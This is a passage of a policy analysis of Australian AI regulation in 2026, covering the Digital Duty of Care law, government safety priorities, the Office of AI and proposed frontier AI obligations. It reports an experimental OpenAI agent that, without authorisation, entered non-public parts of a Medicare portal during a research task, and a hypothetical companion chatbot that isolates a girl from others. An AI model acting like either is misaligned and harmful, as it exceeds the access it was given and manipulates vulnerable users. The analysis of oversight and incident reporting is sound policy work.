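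- The Therapeutic Goods Administration could step in if the company had claimed that the app treated depression, since that might make it a medical device.

The company might escape all of them. It could have kept the messages secure, made no medical claims and promised nothing about safety, and the codes might not cover a chatbot that slowly draws a child away from other people.

Parliament addressed this gap on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care law. Online services, including AI chatbots, will have to assess the risks in their own design (Goel, 2026, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*). The eSafety Commissioner will enforce the duty. A company that breaches it could pay up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of its global turnover, whichever is greater.

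An amendment by Kate Chaney dealt with companion chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), it covered conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". A friendly tone alone would not qualify. The chatbot in the example probably does, because it discouraged the girl from trusting anyone else. The wording refers to a child, so it would not give a lonely 19-year-old the same protection.

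The law will come too late to help a girl who was harmed in 2026. Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026) reported that the law still needed royal assent, the formal last step, and could apply from December 2027. According to Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026), an analysis of the September draft, the existing codes remain in force during the transition.

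Once the duty applies, a family in the same position could also sue the company. Labor added this right to win the Greens' votes in the Senate, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported. Families could claim for emotional distress and would usually not have to pay the company's legal costs if they lost. They would still need to show that the chatbot had caused the harm, which could be difficult if the girl had been unhappy before she downloaded it.

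The institute could help the eSafety Commissioner with the technical part. Its testers could pose as a 15-year-old girl in several hundred long conversations and count how often the chatbot discouraged her from seeing friends or failed to suggest help. They could then repeat the conversations with the underlying model, without the app's instructions. If the behaviour disappeared, the instructions would be the likely cause. If it remained, other apps built on the same model might have the same fault. These tests could not prove what had made a particular girl ill, which would be a question for doctors and a court.

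The commissioner would also want to see the company's risk assessment, but reports of the new law differ on how she would get it. Goel wrote that companies must submit an assessment at least once a year, while Diario Popular reported that they must keep it for six years and hand it over within 30 days if asked. If she has to ask, she first needs a reason to suspect the company, and an early warning from the institute could give her one.

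The US developer is the hardest to reach. Mondaq reported that the September draft placed the duty on whoever provides a service and on anyone able to exercise day-to-day control over it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change it or cut the app off, so the commissioner might argue that the developer has enough control. That argument would be much weaker if the app company had downloaded an open model. No Australian agency had the authority to make the developer test the model for this kind of harm before renting it out.

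### The safety priorities of July 2026

Two weeks after Charlton described the institute's first tests, the government published a list of work for other parts of government. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which six ministers issued on 20 July 2026, named five priorities:

- a digital duty of care, led by the communications minister
- a second round of privacy reform, led by the Attorney-General
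- AI safety at work, led by the employment minister through a forum with employers and unions
- options in consumer law for surveillance pricing and agentic commerce, led by the assistant minister for competition
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies, also led by the Attorney-General

With surveillance pricing, a seller uses information about a customer to decide how much to charge them. In agentic commerce, an AI agent shops on a person's behalf, which raises the question of who pays if it books the wrong flight.

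The institute's two ministers signed the statement but lead none of the priorities. The statement presents the institute as an existing government achievement, citing its tests of frontier AI, its research with CSIRO and its work with the Network. It also says the project with the Gradient Institute on interacting agents was finished, although earlier that month Charlton had described it as under way. The ministers gave the institute no specific task in any of the five areas, though it could clearly help in several. For example, its testers could check whether a shop's software charges people more when they seem desperate.

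Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, questioned whether the list amounted to a coherent plan. Most of the items were old. The government had promised the duty of care in late 2024 and consultation on privacy reform that year. A royal commission had called for reform of automated decisions in July 2023, after the Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. The Treasury had found only nine months earlier that existing consumer law was largely adequate.

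Fraser also asked who would coordinate the work. The prime minister was setting up an Office of AI in his own department, but its role and powers were unclear. Fraser wanted the institute to have more money, a clearer remit, greater independence and stronger powers over companies that build or use AI.

His complaint that the proposals were old is somewhat weaker now. An old proposal can still be a good one. Parliament passed the duty of care four months later, and the government had published draft privacy reforms by September. The change on consumer law is easier to defend than he allowed, because a review of ordinary products could easily miss the questions raised by AI agents that spend money.

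The criticism about coordination is stronger. Using a customer's browsing history to raise her price may involve both privacy and consumer law, which have different ministers and regulators. Lander & Rogers thought the key questions for business were how the reforms would interact and which regulators would be responsible. The Australian Government (2026) had promised "clarity, certainty and coherence" across portfolios. Officials had given the institute part of the job of delivering this, but a branch head in one department has little influence over six ministers.

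### Reaching a developer before harm occurs

The National AI Plan rests on the view that regulators are "best placed" to judge AI in their own sectors. This view has considerable merit, since a medical regulator knows which errors could kill a patient, and a financial regulator already has access to a bank's records. A single AI regulator would have to learn both fields from the beginning. The Productivity Commission likewise wanted officials to look to existing law first.

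Existing powers may help against some frontier risks. A model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need the genetic material. Laboratories can order custom DNA and RNA, and some suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Australians for AI Safety (2026) pointed out that Australia's import permits do not require buyers to use a supplier that screens orders. The campaigners told biosecurity officials that they could close this gap under the Biosecurity Act 2015, without new legislation.

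The campaigners want an AI Act, so their view that an older law is enough in this case deserves some weight. Their letter also shows a weakness in relying on sector regulators. Officials may have had the necessary power for years, but someone had to notice that it applied to AI and ask them to use it. The institute's monitoring is meant to find such cases.

Some existing regulators can act before harm occurs. Medical software may need approval before sale, and the duty of care will require online services to look for risks in advance. But these laws apply to particular products or services. A developer that has just finished training a general-purpose model may have no product that any regulator oversees, even if the model can already do something dangerous. When the communications minister, Anika Wells, introduced the duty of care, she said, "If you build it, you are responsible for its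 risks" (The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*), but the law is narrower than that because it covers online services.

The OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal in June 2026 is the clearest Australian example of the problem. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Privacy, consumer and medical regulators could not have prevented it by supervising their own sectors better, because no Australian business had chosen to use the agent.

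Waiting also has a drawback. The Conversation's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026) cited the technology scholar David Collingridge's dilemma about control. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what rules it needs, and by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. Sector regulators usually learn from complaints and accidents, so they tend to act late. The institute can shorten the delay by testing early, but it cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds.

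The sector model is therefore convincing for most uses of AI but weak for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2026 the government proposed a separate regulator for frontier AI to fill that gap, with technical help from the institute, iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported.

More powers will also create more technical work. Information Age reported that the eSafety Commissioner had struggled to police large technology companies because she lacked resources and enforcement powers. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, wanted capable people in Australia to test companies' safety claims and warned that "Twelve months isn't long to find them." The society, which publishes Information Age, represents technology workers and so has an interest in such jobs. A shortage of qualified people is still plausible, and the commissioner, the companies and the institute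 may all be trying to hire the same ones.

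## The return to mandatory rules in 2026

The government returned to binding rules on 15 July 2026, seven months after the National AI Plan, when it announced the AI Standards, a proposed law on data centres, AI training and copyright. Its initial reasons had little to do with dangerous models. In November, after learning that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government data portal, it added duties for companies that build frontier AI.

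### The July announcement

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the AI Standards in a speech at the University of Sydney. Information Age called the decision a significant policy pivot and quoted his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". Albanese and colleagues listed four legal duties for large data centres:

- underwrite their own new power supply
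- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it
- use water as efficiently as possible

The government had already published expectations for data centres, which Anthropic and Microsoft accepted in their memorandums in April. The AI Standards would build on those expectations and make the main ones compulsory. To underwrite new electricity supply, a data centre operator might sign a long contract for the output of an unbuilt wind farm. The operator might also have to slow the centre's work on a hot evening, when millions of air conditioners are running.

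The promise on copyright was less precise. Ministers said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works "without the artist's control", while Information Age reported that AI firms would have to compensate Australian creatives. A novelist with control could refuse to let her books be used at any price, but under a compensation scheme she might only receive a payment. By November the government had explored legal changes under which at least some rights holders would be paid when companies train models in Australia, which is closer to compensation than to control.

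Albanese and colleagues listed no duty to test a model or report an incident, and left AI safety mostly to a separate list of consumer priorities, which six ministers published five days later. The July plan therefore did not revive the mandatory guardrails. It addressed a different public concern, the effect of data centres on power bills, water and local communities. Charlton wanted "a clear and enforceable social licence for AI", meaning that companies would have to earn public acceptance by meeting legal conditions.

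### An Office of AI in the prime minister's department

The government set up an Office of AI inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) on the day of the speech. According to PM&C's *Office of AI*, the office would coordinate government agencies to design the AI Standards and turn them into law. It would also "unlock AI training in Australia".

This moved the lead on AI policy away from the industry department. In November 2024 the department had told senators that its minister was responsible for the whole-of-economy approach to safe and responsible AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's records. From July 2026 it was to work closely with the Office of AI on a law that the prime minister's department was coordinating. The industry department kept the institute and the National AI Centre.

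The July announcement formally changed little for the institute. Ministers mentioned it once, as something the consumer priorities would build on, and gave it no new task. But as a branch of the industry department, the institute had benefited from being close to the officials who draft AI policy. Many of those officials would now work in another department, under another minister.

Rules on data centres involve energy, water, planning and copyright as well as technology, and the prime minister's department is better placed than the industry department to settle disputes between ministers. Albanese also wanted to take the plan in August to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders. However, the new office has to both attract AI companies and write rules for them, the same mix of jobs that critics had seen in the industry department.

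The government believes the two jobs support each other. Information Age reported that ministers expected local training to give authorities greater "access and influence" with frontier companies. But when a company has a large investment in Australia, both it and the government have more to lose from a dispute.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. The service is a website with figures about Medicare, administered by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and welfare payments.

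The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation. It lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI said it had not authorised the agent's actions.

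Albanese dated the incident to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of official messages, puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in California at that time.

The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said he did not believe it had reached any personal information, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Both statements were at first based on OpenAI's own review. Services Australia then searched its logs to check whether the agent had done more than the company reported, and in November Albanese said an investigation was still under way. He called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

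### How the warning reached the government and the institute

Three months passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

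OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to the messages, and may have noticed it slightly earlier. It found the case while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody at the company seems to have noticed at the time that an agent had entered a foreign government's system.

OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that staff check this inbox only once a day. They found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, received a written submission on 18 September. Officials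 told her that the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government announced a regulator less than eight weeks later.

The institute learned of the breach on Saturday 19 September and played no part in the initial response. That afternoon an adviser in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the head of cyber security at Services Australia, whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had been busy checking and fixing the problem. The adviser suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, the institute's head, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

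McDonald's priorities were reasonable, since an agency with an intruder in its system should first fix the vulnerability. The weakness was that there was no route for reporting an AI system that had misbehaved. Services Australia treated the case as an ordinary cyber incident, and the directorate was the natural place to send it. But the directorate is one of the institute's two listed technical partners, and it had known for four days. The institute, which is responsible for monitoring AI harm, could have asked early on whether the agent had visited other government sites and whether other models had done the same.

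The officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff noticed that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas and was promising to publish new ones within 6 or 12 business days. McDonald planned to ask the company to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline since 15 September, so the risk of further attacks did not justify this secrecy. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had made the breach public by 24 September.

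### The October hearing and the police statement

Parliament's joint committee on AI questioned OpenAI at a hearing in October. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* in Computertrends, a Czech trade publication. Without such a law, each company could decide whether to disclose an incident.

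At the same inquiry, Kate Chaney asked about prosecuting OpenAI, which several Australian AI experts had called for. The Australian Federal Police replied in writing in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun a criminal investigation, and saw "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage".

The police said only that nobody had formally complained, which leaves open what an investigation would have found. Some reports treated this answer as proof that the company had broken no law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news republishing site Head Topics, stated that as fact. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because its conduct was technically legal, he did not answer directly.

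### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the incident with Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the institute. Its *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, asked whether existing laws, responsibilities and channels for sharing information were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. The review was the institute's first known involvement in the case apart from Conroy's enquiry.

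The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. The main ones concern these subjects:

- **Reporting.** The government should consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time. It should also explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses.
- **Criminal law.** Agencies should consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.
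- **Government systems.** Agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen their basic defences and connect fewer systems to the internet.
- **Expertise and contact with companies.** The institute should consider what capacity it needs for research and for evaluating AI. The government should encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia.
- **Crisis plans.** Agencies responsible for national crisis plans should study how AI could affect the dangers those plans cover, and report by the end of 2026.

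Albanese presented the first recommendation more firmly than it was written. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes him telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) gives the wording as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The difference matters less because the government separately promised compulsory reporting for frontier companies on the same day.

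The fixed deadline would also need a starting point. If a company had 72 hours from discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to write by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a company that monitors its agents less carefully would have less to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor what agents do.

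The recommendations for government systems deal with the last nine days. Head Topics reported that Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, estimated that attackers usually exploit a weakness about 10 hours after it is discovered, down from two and a half years. By that estimate, checking an inbox once a day is too slow for any warning. Concerns also extended beyond Medicare. In October, officials had taken down several government websites for urgent repairs after overseas researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language.

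The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Outsiders cannot check his claim against the findings, or find out what the review concluded about the handling of OpenAI's email.

### The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm

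Criminal liability usually depends on what a person did and intended. In the Medicare case, no OpenAI employee is known to have told the agent to enter the portal, and an AI agent cannot stand trial. Burke wanted to rule out the defence that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The suggested offence would solve this by making liability depend on the company's precautions. As Information Age described it, a prosecutor would have to show that the company was responsible for developing a model, that the model engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials.

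In a case like the Medicare breach, the argument would mainly be about whether the developer took reasonable steps. The prosecutor might point out that OpenAI let an experimental model use the internet without its full safeguards and took weeks to notice the result. The company could reply that it had limited the agent in other ways, that nobody had foreseen this behaviour and that the harm was small. A court would need evidence of what careful developers normally do, which the institute could help supply.

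The offence targets developers. If a business downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and releases it, the developer may have taken every reasonable step even though the business did not. To cover that business, the government would need another rule or a wider definition of who develops a model. The review asked agencies only to consider the offence, so they may still decide against it.

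### Six obligations for frontier AI companies

On 10 November Albanese, Marles, Burke and Ayres announced that the AI Standards would include safety and security rules for frontier AI. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman lists six obligations. A company would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
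2. identify and manage serious risks from its models
3. allow independent evaluation of its models
4. notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly
5. maintain and publish frameworks for safety and security
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

All six proposals reflect advice that the joint committee on AI had sent Albanese in a letter of 12 October. They therefore had some support in parliament before ministers announced them and did not come from the rapid review alone.

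The first obligation may matter most for cases like the Medicare breach. OpenAI had not released the agent to anyone, so a law that applied only from a product's launch would not have covered it. Controls "throughout development" could cover an experimental model that can reach the internet, even if the company trains it in another country. Enforcing these controls against a foreign company would be difficult, but a company that also sells products in Australia has business there that it could lose.

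### The regulator and the institute

A new regulator would enforce the obligations and could impose "significant penalties". The institute would supply technical expertise and, according to officials quoted by Information Age, carry out the independent assessments of models. Head Topics and Computertrends both reported instead that the regulator would do the evaluations. The officials' account is probably more reliable, but the bill will have to specify who does them.

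A company's cooperation with the institute currently depends on a memorandum that either side can ignore. If the officials' version becomes law, the company might have to give the institute access to a new frontier model once the model is trained. The institute would test the model and report its findings. The regulator would decide whether the company had managed the risks properly and whether to seek a penalty.

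The change would also make the institute's work more open to challenge. In the Network's joint exercises, a faulty test produced a slightly misleading score, and participants learned a useful lesson about methods. A company facing a large fine would have its lawyers look for such faults. The institute would need to keep records good enough for a court, repeat its tests and explain how sure it was of each result.

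Separating the two jobs has advantages. A company may be more willing to discuss a problem with testers who cannot fine it, and the regulator can assess the institute's evidence independently. The first advantage depends on companies knowing which results the institute will pass on, a question that already arises with existing regulators.

### The obligations compared with the ten guardrails

The government had now proposed binding rules for AI safety twice in 26 months, for largely different groups:

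| | Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier obligations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Developers and deployers, including ordinary businesses | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Trigger | A high-risk use or a general-purpose model | A model at the edge of current capability, with no threshold yet |
| Risk and security | Reduce foreseeable harm, protect the system and govern its data | Manage serious risks and secure models during development and deployment |
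| Testing | Test before release and monitor afterwards; developers might certify themselves | Allow independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Deployers report failures to developers | Companies notify the government |
| Transparency | Publish an accountability process, inform people and share information with deployers | Publish safety and security frameworks |
| People affected by decisions | Human oversight and a way to challenge the outcome | No specific duty announced |
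| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new AI regulator, depending on the legal option | A new regulator, with the institute's help |
| Outcome | Never enacted | Bill expected in 2027 |

For the most advanced models, the 2026 proposal is stricter in two ways. The 2024 guardrails might have let a developer assess its own compliance, while the new obligations would involve outsiders in the assessment. The guardrails also did not clearly require developers to tell the government when a model caused an incident. If they had been in force in June 2026, OpenAI might have had to report the training of a very large model, but probably not the breach of the Medicare portal.

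For nearly everyone else, the new proposal is much weaker. The guardrails would have imposed duties on a supermarket chain, a hospital or a bank whenever it used high-risk AI. Piper Alderman told its clients that most Australian organisations are not frontier AI companies and that the new obligations are not directed at them.

### What high-risk uses still lack

The frontier rules would probably not cover the CV-screening tool, because a program can reject people unfairly without being powerful. Its maker would have no new duty to compare men's and women's scores before selling it. Even if the tool used a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage only "serious risks", and nobody has said whether unfair rejection in one company's hiring would count.

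Other reforms might partly help a rejected job applicant. Under the December privacy rules, she should learn more about automated decisions, and Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* expected further privacy reform to change the rules on consent and the use of personal information. The July priorities on AI at work and automated decisions would help her less. AI at work is only an item on a forum's agenda, and the priority on automated decisions would cover a federal welfare decision but not a supermarket's hiring.

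The National AI Plan still applies to these uses, including its promise of targeted laws where needed. Parliament passed the online duty of care within a year of the plan, which shows that the government can keep that promise. But that law covers online services, and makers of hiring, tenancy or credit software have no equivalent duty.

It makes sense to start with frontier companies because they are few and rich, no existing regulator supervises them, and a serious failure could affect many people at once. The government can also write rules for them faster than for every business that uses AI. But the industry department found a gap in the law on developers in 2024, and the frontier proposal would close it only for the largest of them.

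### Reactions

Researchers had called the July plan incomplete before the Medicare breach became known. ADM+S published a comment that welcomed the AI Standards and the Office of AI as "a good starting point" but asked for more on misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps. Most of these harms come from everyday use, so the November obligations would only partly address them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported incident reporting, one part of the November package, in their October evidence to parliament. It is among the less burdensome obligations and would also bind their competitors. Their evidence does not show that they would accept independent evaluation or criminal penalties, both of which could burden them far more.

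The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its head, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The immediate effect on other businesses is small, although the law firm Piper Alderman advised them to check their suppliers' contracts and their own plans for AI incidents.

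In July, *Australia's AI complacency* (Shoebridge, 2026), an opinion piece published by the think tank Strategic Analysis Australia, criticised both the government and the main opposition, the Coalition, for offering no answers to the country's most pressing problems. The Coalition's position could decide whether the bill passes, because Labor would need another party's support in the Senate, as it did when it relied on the Greens' votes to pass the duty of care. A law limited to frontier companies might meet the "last resort" test that two Coalition senators set in 2024, because no existing regulator does the job.

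Albanese said the US midterm elections, in which data centres and AI regulation were prominent issues, had proved him right by showing that AI companies would lose community support without a social licence. This argument supports the July rules on power and water more strongly than it supports model testing, which few voters will ever see.

### Thresholds, penalties and money

Ministers announced the November obligations without a draft bill or a starting date. They must first define a frontier AI company. Piper Alderman suggested that the test could use computing power, a model's capability, revenue or another measure. Computing power is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. A capability test would track risk more closely, but someone would have to evaluate a model before knowing whether its developer had to allow evaluation.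 A revenue test would miss a small company with a powerful model.

The government also has to define "serious risk", "incident" and "rapidly". If companies had to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, the institute could receive thousands of trivial notices. If they had to report only proven harm, the Medicare breach might not have qualified, since no personal information is known to have been exposed.

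A company may hide a near miss if reporting it could lead to a fine. The joint committee wanted to expand limited use protections, which restrict when an agency can use information that a company volunteers as evidence against it. But a broad protection could let a careless company avoid punishment by confessing quickly. The government could protect reports of near misses, which it would seldom discover by itself, and still punish the failure to report actual breaches. It accepted the review's recommendation to explore such protections but did not mention them when it announced the six obligations. It also has not said how large the penalties would be or whether directors would be personally liable.

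The government has not announced whether the regulator will be a new agency or part of an existing one. The choice will affect how soon the regulator can start and how independent it is of the ministers who want AI investment. Business Standard reported that the government would include the regulator in the AI bills it was already writing.

The institute's funding is just as uncertain. The review asked it to work out what capacity it needs, which suggests nobody had yet calculated the cost of its new role. Under the budget published in December 2025, its funding falls by about a quarter in 2027–28, the first full financial year after the government plans to introduce the law. Evaluating every frontier company's models would take more staff and computing power than the institute has, unless it accepted tests by overseas partners.

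Ministers promised further details of the AI Standards by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. The joint committee's full report was due on 30 November.
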